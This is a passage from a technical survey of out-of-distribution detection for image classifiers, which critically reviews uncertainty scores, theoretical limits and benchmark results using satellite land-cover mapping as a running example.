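Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region l, the logits are f(x) = Vₗx + aₗ, where the matrix Vₗ has one row for each class. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure.

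The theorem assumes that no Vₗ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0 there is a scaling factor α > 0 and a class k such that

pₖ(αx) ≥ 1 − ε,

and the confidence tends to 1 as α grows.

Multiplying x by larger and larger factors moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually stays in one of them, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate then exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the highest rate. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the margin still grows without limit after the logits are divided by a constant.

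Hein and colleagues call the condition on the rows very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The need for α to grow freely is a more serious restriction, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and so the theorem does not directly apply to images. The researchers therefore tried its construction on 10,000 random-noise images, using networks trained on four sets of pictures. They multiplied each noise image by the smallest factor that gave a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28.1 for house numbers. When they moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

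So there are regions of high confidence among valid images too, but the images in those regions are not realistic. At a factor of 8.1, the median for a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, about 88% of the pixel values reach the maximum. A satellite tile like that would be almost entirely white. The result does not show whether solar farms, thin cloud or a new sensor would produce images in such regions. It also does not cover networks that are not piecewise linear, such as vision transformers.

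Some classifiers do become less confident farther from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from terms of the form exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to a training point. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the logits are 2.04·exp(−(x + 1)²) for A and 2.04·exp(−(x − 1)²) for B. The confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, as before, but 0.51 at x = 3 and 0.50 at x = 10. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from all training points, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability. They considered it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

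### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the image is ambiguous or that the model has learned too little about images of its kind. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data that more data would not reduce, given the chosen type of model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the range of inputs for which it is valid. The division between the two depends on the information in the model's input. For example, a tile that is ambiguous at a resolution of ten metres may be clear at one metre.

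The output of a single network does not separate the two. Several networks can, because they may disagree. Let each network give its own class probabilities for an image. Then

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + mutual information.

The average of the entropies estimates the aleatoric part. The mutual information between the label and the choice of network measures disagreement among the networks and estimates the epistemic part.

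| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so a rule that uses only the average cannot distinguish them. The mutual information is 0.37 when the models contradict each other and 0 when both give the same ambiguous prediction. An operator who flags images by mutual information could therefore leave the tile with trees, a pond and barns out of the queue if all the models give it the same mixed prediction. In the bottom row, the models agree on a confident label, and the mutual information is 0 whether or not that label is right.

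Haußmann and colleagues count a change of domain, such as a new region or sensor, as epistemic uncertainty. They add that not all methods report higher uncertainty after such a change, because most are calibrated only for data like the training data. More data from the original domain does not remove the problem, since even a million extra tiles of European farmland would teach the classifier nothing about solar farms.

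### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting parameters. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this method as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods for estimating uncertainty. The operator averages the members' probabilities and uses either the entropy of the average or the mutual information as the uncertainty score.

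Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal an unfamiliar image because the training data constrain their outputs only on images like those in the training set. If each one-dimensional image x is given a second number y that is 0 throughout the training set, the classifiers σ(2x + y) and σ(2x − y) have identical outputs on every training image. At x = 1 and y = 10, the first gives B a probability of almost 1 and the second gives it 0.0003. The mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so the ensemble flags an image that either member alone would have accepted.

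This depends on the members having learned different responses to y. Developers commonly use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights that aren't needed to fit the data. It would push the weight on y towards zero in both networks, and both would then give the image a confidence of 0.88. An ensemble also doesn't help with the original case of x = 10. Members with slopes of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all put the probability of B above 0.999999 there, because they have all learned from the training data that larger x means B. Similarly, if darkness reliably indicates water in the training tiles, each member of a land-cover ensemble may learn to use it. If all of them give the solar farm a 0.95 probability of being water, the mutual information is zero.

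Monte Carlo dropout produces the disagreement from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. Monte Carlo dropout continues this random switching after training. The system runs each image through the network perhaps 30 times and treats each run as a member of an ensemble. This avoids training several networks, but the runs share one set of parameters, so they may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

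Disagreement between models may be less informative when the models are larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapses as models become more complex, and proposed that a large network already acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. Averaging explains the effect, because if single members vary independently around a common mean, the average of ten members has a tenth of the variance of one. Two large networks could therefore agree closely even when the smaller networks within them disagree. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting larger models into diverse sub-models.

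More training data can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues put a Bayesian last layer on top of fixed image features and trained it to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible parameters narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar images fell towards the level of an ordinary network. They argue that with unlimited ordinary data the epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar images would still exist. This holds only if the data vary in every direction that matters. In the example with y, unlimited images at y = 0 would leave the weight on y as uncertain as before. Real images probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so a collapse in epistemic uncertainty is plausible, but some could remain.

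### Scores designed for unfamiliar images

ODIN and the energy score are both meant to get more information from an existing classifier. ODIN first changes the image very slightly to raise the confidence of the predicted class, then computes the maximum softmax probability at a high temperature, often around 1,000. The method relies on this change tending to raise confidence more for ordinary images than for unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues point out that ODIN cannot detect the inputs in their theorem, because its first step moves them towards even higher confidence.

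The energy score is

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)),

and a high energy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Unlike softmax, it depends on the overall level of the logits. If every logit of the solar farm were lower by 3, the softmax confidence would still be 0.95, but the energy would rise from −4.25 to −1.25. The mixed tile has an energy of −2.24, so a threshold between −2.24 and −1.25 would accept that tile and flag the altered solar farm. With the logits from the running case, however, the energy is −4.25 for the solar farm and −4.09 for the wheat field, which makes the solar farm look more familiar.

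The Mahalanobis score looks one step further back, at the features, which are the numbers that enter the network's last layer. From the training images the developer computes a mean feature vector μ꜀ for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those means. With φ for the features of a new image, the score is

minimum over classes c of (φ − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ꜀).

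This score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of the usual spread. In the one-dimensional example, with x as the feature, the score is 0 at x = 1 and 81 at x = 10, so this rule rejects the image that the confidence rule accepted.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer collects images from outside the known classes and trains the network to give equal probabilities on them:

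loss = average error on labelled ordinary images + λ × average divergence from equal probabilities on outliers.

The number λ sets the weight of the outliers. For the land-cover map, every outlier has a target of 0.25 for each of the four classes. As with an "other" class, whether this helps with solar farms depends on which outliers the developer chose.

Hein and colleagues used a similar loss with noise images as outliers. One version also searches around each noise image for the variant that the network is most confident about, and lowers the confidence there. For digits, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 before this change and 3 × 10¹⁵ after it. For a set of photographs with 100 classes, the factor stayed at 9.9. Training can therefore push the confident regions further out, but the theorem still applies to the resulting network.

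In an experiment by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most of the test collections, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. A network that has learned to be uncertain about anything unusual may stop recognising the wheat field under snow.

### Distance-aware networks and feature collapse

Three designs build distance from the training data into the classifier. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) applies the RBF idea to learned features. It keeps a centre for each class and computes exp(−d²/(2s²)), where d is the distance from that centre to the image's features after a learned linear transformation, and s is a length scale. The value is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of s and 0.01 at 3s. The system flags the image if the value is low for every class.

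SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) replace the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the uncertainty about an output grows with distance from the training points up to a fixed maximum. SNGP approximates the process with random features, and DUE uses a small set of learned reference points. All three designs need only one pass through one network, so they take less compute to run than an ensemble.

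Their common weakness is feature collapse, where the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as an ordinary one. If a land-cover network's features record darkness and smoothness but not rows of panels, a solar farm and a lake have the same features, and no distance between features can separate them. The Mahalanobis score has this weakness too. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network's training had not required it to distinguish the two, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

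The three designs try to prevent collapse by making distances between features follow distances between inputs:

L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0.

The lower bound prevents two different images from having the same features. DUQ encourages such a bound with a penalty on the gradient during training, while SNGP and DUE limit how strongly each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most c times the change in the input, with c below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its size or stretch it by a factor of about 58. The bound fails across layers that reduce the number of values, since these must map some different inputs to the same output.

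Distance between inputs is a doubtful measure of familiarity, because shifting a tile of farmland sideways by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than replacing a lake with a dark solar farm would.

### Density models

Another approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable each image is under the training distribution, and flag the improbable ones. This works well in the one-dimensional example, where the density at x = 10 is almost zero, but it can fail badly with real images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that one kind of generative model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Such models learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are not specific to clothing.

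Researchers disagree about what this failure means. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the estimated density. In their view, a handwritten digit would never appear in a collection of clothing, so a perfect model would give it a probability of zero and detect it every time. Li and colleagues object that the density of ordinary images is the wrong quantity to use, even when it is estimated correctly. They take ordinary data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging points of low density under the true model gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the data very badly but gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers.

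The two positions are compatible because the curves in Li and colleagues' example overlap, while the digits and clothing presumably do not. Zhang and colleagues prove that a wrong model can outperform the true one when there is overlap. This matters for the land-cover map if unfamiliar tiles can pass for ordinary ones, and the ginseng field under black plastic suggests that some can.

### Limits on every detector

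Whatever score it uses, a rule that accepts 95% of ordinary images accepts some large set of possible images. If an unfamiliar source produces only images from that set, the rule misses all of them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score, there are unfamiliar sources on which it does no better than guessing at every threshold. Suppose that 1,000 different ordinary tiles all have an uncertainty of 0.09, and a faulty archive delivers the same one of these tiles whenever it should deliver any of the thousand. This changes the distribution of images without changing the distribution of scores. Few operators would call the repeated tile unfamiliar, so this example partly reflects how broad the definition of an unfamiliar source is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which unfamiliar sources they want to detect. They also show that no method can be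 perfect if the same image could come from both an ordinary and an unfamiliar source.

A learning-theory version of the problem asks whether any training procedure can find a good detector from ordinary images alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work, and the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives the following definition. Let S be a training set of n ordinary images, A(S) the rule that procedure A learns from it, and R(h) the expected loss of rule h on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar images. Detection is learnable if some procedure satisfies

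average over S of [R(A(S)) − lowest R(h) among the available rules] ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks to zero and is the same for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If those pairs include every possibility, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. For example, if covered ginseng can look exactly like water, the best decision on such a tile depends on how common unfamiliar tiles are, and ordinary training images contain no information about that.

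Fang and colleagues show that even with no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images, detection remains unlearnable for rules of limited flexibility that can accept unlimited numbers of different images. Without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a tile of 64 by 64 pixels with three bands of 256 levels has 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible values, so a guarantee that depends on exploring them is of no use to an operator.

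Under stronger assumptions, detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this is true if every unfamiliar image is more than a fixed distance τ from every ordinary one, though the number of training images needed may depend on the distribution. If the ordinary images also fit within a region of known size, the same number of training images is enough for all distributions. The paper's procedure for this setting accepts an image only if it lies within τ of a training image. It therefore misses no unfamiliar images, and false alarms become rarer as the training images cover more of the space of ordinary images. Conformal prediction, by contrast, limits false alarms but not misses.

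The operator would have to know τ, and a solar farm that resembles a lake could be closer than τ. In the worst case, the number of training images needed also grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have favourable properties, but they do not identify them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

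### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem. A score computed from logits measures only label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which known class is correct. A score computed from features measures their distance from the training features. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source, and training a classifier only on the known classes does not require it to learn the information needed to determine this.

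Li and colleagues tried to measure how much error would remain even with the best possible score. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do because it does not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Some error still remained, and for the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, it was over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, but a curved boundary might separate the features better than the flat one a linear classifier uses.

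Other errors came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which kind of unfamiliar image will appear. Adding a logit score to a feature score helped only in some cases.

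An imperfect score may still be worth using. An image of a new class often matches none of the known classes well, which tends to raise label uncertainty, though nothing guarantees it. Li and colleagues' figures offer some support for using such a score. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, logit scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models, whereas random scores would have missed 95%. On the invented day of 10,000 tiles, a 60% miss rate means 40 catches in a queue of 535, or about 13 reviews per catch. The threshold is therefore useful if catching an unfamiliar tile is worth the effort of about 13 reviews.

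The average hides cases where the score is useless. On pictures of striped textures, every logit score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance. If solar farms are like the striped textures, the same threshold would send 500 images for review and catch only five of the 100 solar farms, or one per 100 reviews. The reply therefore works for an operator who has some evidence about which unfamiliar images to expect, but it is much weaker for one who wants protection against anything new.

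Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how likely the image is under both the unfamiliar source and the ordinary one. Estimating it requires a description of the unfamiliar source, so their proposal also depends on the specification that Zhang and colleagues call for.

These results do not show how often real images fall where a score fails. The theorems prove that some confident inputs exist and that some sources get through, but they do not describe the solar farms, snow and new sensors that an operator will meet. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier is confident on infinitely long stretches in both directions. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would still catch every unfamiliar image if they all fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while flagging only about 10% of ordinary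 images, but it would catch none if they all fell around x = 3. The operator needs a sample of unfamiliar images to find out where they fall.

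## Tests on unfamiliar images when nobody is attacking

Researchers test how well an uncertainty score picks out unfamiliar images by first training a classifier on one collection. They then compute the score for new images from the same collection, which count as ordinary, and for images from another collection, which count as unfamiliar. They summarise how well the score separates the two groups with AUROC and FPR95. The result depends largely on the second collection. In one study of satellite tiles, the same method separated lakes perfectly from the classes the network had trained on, but did little better than guessing on highways.

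### Benchmarks made from photographs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that unfamiliar pictures typically got lower confidence than ordinary ones, and their softmax baseline is still the usual point of comparison. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes a shared benchmark for comparing the many methods that followed, with results for nearly 40 on ImageNet alone. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark gives everyone the same trained networks and data splits, and sorts the collections of unfamiliar images into near and far by how much their subjects differ from the training classes.

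One training collection is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its near sets are CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, and TinyImageNet. Its far sets show handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and scenes. OpenOOD counts unfamiliar images as positives, so its FPR95 measures false alarms rather than misses.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests OpenMax, an older method that estimates a probability of "unknown" alongside the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary set, OpenMax's AUROC is 0.898 on street numbers and 0.869 on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs are close, but FPR95 rises from 25% on street numbers to 48% on CIFAR-100. On the invented day of 10,000 tiles, catching 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones would take about 2,600 reviews at the lower rate and 4,850 at the higher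 one.

The softmax baseline does about as well. *AOE* (2026) gives these averages:

| Training collection | Unfamiliar sets | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 59% |

For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the far sets are slightly harder on average than the near ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.821 on the two near sets and between 0.761 and 0.792 on the four far ones. Its averages match those in *AOE*, so both papers probably used the same networks, and its figures aren't independent confirmation. Still, an operator can't assume that an image will be easy to detect because it looks obviously foreign to a person.

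Newer methods improve the results unevenly. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests a score that also uses the distance to the centre of each class. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, it beats softmax on every unfamiliar set except when CIFAR-10 is the unfamiliar set for a network trained on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the ordinary set, it gains most on textures and does worse than softmax on SSB-hard, a near set. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained to match pictures with text, and compares each image with the names of known classes and with words for other things. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary set, its AUROC is 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.918 on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet, it is 0.967 on textures and 0.842 on NINCO, another near set. Because such a model has trained on a huge range of pictures, it may already have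 seen the "unfamiliar" classes, even though they are not on the list of labels.

The best score can also depend on whether the operator wants to catch unfamiliar images or prediction errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary set. Mutual information separated unfamiliar images from ordinary ones most reliably, but according to the paper this can change with the kind of shift and the set-up. For selective prediction, which aims to avoid errors, the best measure was the one that matched the loss used to judge the predictions.

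These results are all averages over image collections that happened to be available, not random samples of the images a classifier will meet in use. An AUROC of 0.907 on digits, street numbers, textures and places is therefore not an estimate of how well the method would detect images of solar farms, and adding more collections of photographs would not solve this problem.

### Tests at a false alarm rate of 1%

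An analyst who can review only a few ordinary images needs a detector that works at a very low false alarm rate. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, argue that many real systems need a rate of 1% or less, and they measured only this part of the ROC curve. If A is the area under the curve between false alarm rates of 0 and 0.01, their measure is

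½ · [1 + (A − 0.00005) / (0.01 − 0.00005)].

The measure rescales the area so that guessing, with an area of 0.00005, scores 0.5 and a perfect detector, with an area of 0.01, scores 1. A score of 0.75 means that the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over false alarm rates up to 1%. A score of 0.52 means that it catches between 4% and 5%.

Everett and colleagues compared softmax confidence, a deep ensemble of five networks, and a dropout ensemble, which runs each of five networks ten times with random units switched off. They used mutual information as the score for both ensembles. The table shows seven of their ten pairs, along with the results of their own training method.

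| Ordinary set | Unfamiliar set | Softmax | Deep ensemble | Dropout ensemble | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Street numbers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Street numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
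| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope (objects) | 0.51 | – | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Random noise | 0.62 | – | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Softmax confidence performed close to guessing on every pair of real collections in the table. None of the three existing methods reliably distinguished handwritten digits from random noise (second row). At a false alarm rate of 1%, a softmax rule that performed like this would probably catch fewer than the 30% of unfamiliar tiles assumed in the invented strict setting.

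Everett and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods fail at low false alarm rates is too strong for the dropout ensemble, which scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 against noise and 0.97 on clothing against handwritten digits (a pair not in the table). The networks in the deep ensemble were trained partly on images altered to cause wrong labels and tested with dropout switched off, so their poor results may not carry over to an ensemble trained normally.

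Their training method tries to make mutual information rise with distance from the training images. At each step, the program moves the pixels of an ordinary image slightly, in the direction that lowers the ensemble's mutual information. It then adjusts the networks so that the altered image gets a higher mutual information than the original, by an amount proportional to the size of the move. If U is the mutual information, x the original, x′ the altered image, ε the size of the move and K the number of classes, the loss is

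classification error + 5 · [(U(x′) − U(x)) / ln K − ε / 0.02]².

The program draws ε at random between 0 and 0.02, on a scale where most of the collections have pixel values from 0 to 1. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, the target rise is half of ln 10, or about 1.15. Unlike outlier exposure, the method needs no unfamiliar images.

It improved most results and separated four of the five training collections from noise almost perfectly. But it did worse than the ordinary dropout ensemble on CIFAR-10 against street numbers, and it reached only 0.58 on the ImageNet classes against Adaptiope, an average catch rate of about 16%. It also reduced label accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet classes, and raised the training time for the ImageNet classes from 14 to 39 GPU-hours. An operator would have to weigh the extra catches against more wrong labels on ordinary images.

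### Dirichlet prior networks on satellite tiles

Results on photographs may not predict results on satellite imagery well. In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods and benchmarks are poorly suited to satellite images because labelled data are scarce, scenes have structure at several scales, and distribution shifts are large. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* mentions only five studies of out-of-distribution detection in remote sensing, including one that adapted ODIN to radar images.

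One of the earliest tests is in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Satellite Image Classification* (Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues, 2021). It used So2Sat LCZ42, a dataset of about half a million Sentinel-2 image patches labeled with 17 "local climate zones". Ten of the zones are kinds of urban land, six are other kinds of land, and one is water.

Their classifier is a Dirichlet prior network. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities, so it can distinguish a confident 50:50 prediction from complete uncertainty about the probabilities. The network sets one parameter per class, αₖ = exp(zₖ), and the sum of these parameters, α₀, is called the precision. The negative logarithm of α₀ is the energy score from the previous section, so the precision and the energy score rank images identically. The training differs, extending outlier exposure by also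 pushing the logits down on the outliers.

In the running example, the energy score made the solar farm look more familiar than the wheat field. Training with outliers is meant to correct this by bringing the solar farm's precision below 1. To test whether the effect extends to other kinds of outliers, Gawlikowski and colleagues used a kind of image that was absent from both the ordinary images and the outliers in the training set. They also trained a separate network only to tell ordinary images from outliers. The AUROCs below are for patches from regions that were not in the training set.

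| Ordinary images | Outliers in training | Unfamiliar test images | Softmax confidence | Mutual information | Precision | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban land | Other land | Water | 0.955 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.907 |
| Red band | Green band | Blue band | 0.740 | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.603 |
| Urban land and vegetation | Rock and pavement | Water | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.537 |

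Predictive uncertainty beat the separate network in all three tests. In the bottom row, the separate network performed close to chance, and its results varied widely between runs. This is probably because it only had to learn to distinguish rock and pavement from cities and vegetation, which doesn't determine how it should classify water. The Dirichlet network also had to learn to recognise each ordinary class, and water matched none of them well.

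Softmax confidence comes from the same Dirichlet network, so its figures already benefit from the outliers. The table therefore doesn't show how an ordinary land-cover classifier would do. Water is also easy to detect as unfamiliar when the known classes are all urban. A harder case for an operator would be dark solar panels when water is a known class, and the study doesn't test anything like that.

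The mutual information score in the bottom row also did worse in new regions, with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.956 on patches from the same regions as the training set. An operator who tests a detector only on held-out patches from familiar regions would therefore overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing*, extended the work to two collections of aerial photographs and to changes of sensor and region. They avoided the original version of the method because it can give an ambiguous tile nearly the same output as an unfamiliar one. Many ordinary tiles are ambiguous, since land-cover classes resemble one another. They also suggest that a network trained on European images, with African ones as outliers, could handle images from Asia. However, the result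 for the blue band was weak after training with the green band as the outlier, which is a reason to test this suggestion before relying on it.

Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution do not perform well in general. *probly* (2026) compared measures of epistemic uncertainty on ImageNet, using two near and two far sets of unfamiliar images. Evidential models, which also predict a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, were among the worst. The satellite results may therefore be due more to the outliers than to the Dirichlet distribution.

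### TARDIS and its 17 set-ups

A detector can also use the numbers inside the network, called activations, and ignore the predicted probabilities. Ekim and colleagues built one for satellite imagery, called TARDIS. It starts from a trained model, a set of ordinary images and a batch of images of unknown origin, which may be ordinary, unfamiliar or a mixture. Nobody has to label the batch. The method works in four steps:

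1. Run all the images through the model, record the activations of one layer, and reduce them to a short list of numbers for each image.
2. Sort the images into clusters with similar activations.
3. Look at the share of known ordinary images in each cluster. If it reaches a set level, such as 10%, label the unknown images in that cluster as ordinary. If not, label them as unfamiliar.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict these provisional labels from the activations, and use it on all later images.

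For example, a cluster with 6 known and 20 unknown images is 23% known, so the 20 unknown images count as ordinary. A cluster with 1 known and 30 unknown images is 3% known, so the 30 unknown images count as unfamiliar. The land-cover model does not change, and its accuracy stays the same.

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on the EuroSAT tiles and on xBD, a collection of detailed satellite images from before and after disasters. For comparison, they trained the same detector with the true labels for ordinary and unfamiliar images. In 13 of the 17 set-ups, the difference in AUROC between the two versions was not statistically significant. The results for the ten held-out EuroSAT classes were:

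| Held-out class | AUROC, provisional labels | AUROC, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sea or lake | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forest | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Industrial | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pasture | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Annual crop | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Permanent crop | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Residential | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| River | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Highway | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Even with the true labels, the detector could hardly tell highways from the other classes. A pixel in these tiles is ten metres wide, so a road takes up only a few pixels and the rest of the tile shows the fields or houses around it. That probably also explains the low figure for rivers. A large solar farm that fills a tile might be easier to detect than a road, but a small one at the edge of a field could be just as hard.

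In the seven set-ups where conditions changed but the classes did not, AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The lowest was for tiles from eastern Europe after training on western Europe. Among the disaster images, the AUROC was 1.00 for floods in Nepal and the American Midwest, 0.95 for the area of one Portuguese wildfire before and after the fire, and 0.93 for two fires in California. The Californian fires make up two of the 17 set-ups, with each fire serving once as the unfamiliar one, and the two results were identical.

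### Activations compared with predictive uncertainty

Ekim and colleagues also ran softmax confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score on the same set-ups, along with two methods that use activations. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and NAP compares the pattern of active units with the patterns from training. They give these average AUROCs:

| Method | New classes | Changed conditions |
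|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ReAct | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| NAP | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| TARDIS | 0.95 | 0.98 |

TARDIS has the highest averages in this table, but they do not match its individual results. Its ten AUROCs for held-out classes average 0.875 with provisional labels and 0.908 with true ones, while the table gives 0.95. If 0.875 is right, TARDIS did slightly worse than softmax confidence on new classes. Its seven results for changed conditions average 0.946, which is below the table's 0.98 but above the 0.92 for softmax. So TARDIS probably has an advantage when a new region or event changes how known classes look, but it is unclear whether it has one for new classes.

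The comparison also favours TARDIS, because it learns from a batch of the images it will have to detect, while softmax confidence uses none of them. An operator could collect such a batch, since it needs no labels, but in the tests every image in the batch was unfamiliar. These images made up 17% of the images at the clustering stage when pasture was the held-out class, and 46% for the two floods. Ekim and colleagues take the good results at both levels as evidence that the balance of familiar and unfamiliar images matters little, but on the invented day only 1% of tiles are unfamiliar.

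The provisional labels could become unreliable if just 1% of the batch were unfamiliar. A worldwide trial used 500 known and 1,200 unknown images and 150 clusters. With 30% of the images set aside for validation, that leaves about eight images per cluster. Even if all 1,200 unknown images were ordinary, a cluster of eight would have about a 6% chance of containing no known image, and the method would then label all eight as unfamiliar. This is a rough calculation, because clusters vary in size. But with so few unfamiliar images in the batch, these wrong labels could easily outnumber the correct ones.

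*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for tests in which unfamiliar images are rare. Precision here is the share of images in the queue that are unfamiliar, so the area falls when many of them are false alarms. This measure is informative for an operator only if the test set has a realistic share of unfamiliar images.

### Differences that leave the label correct

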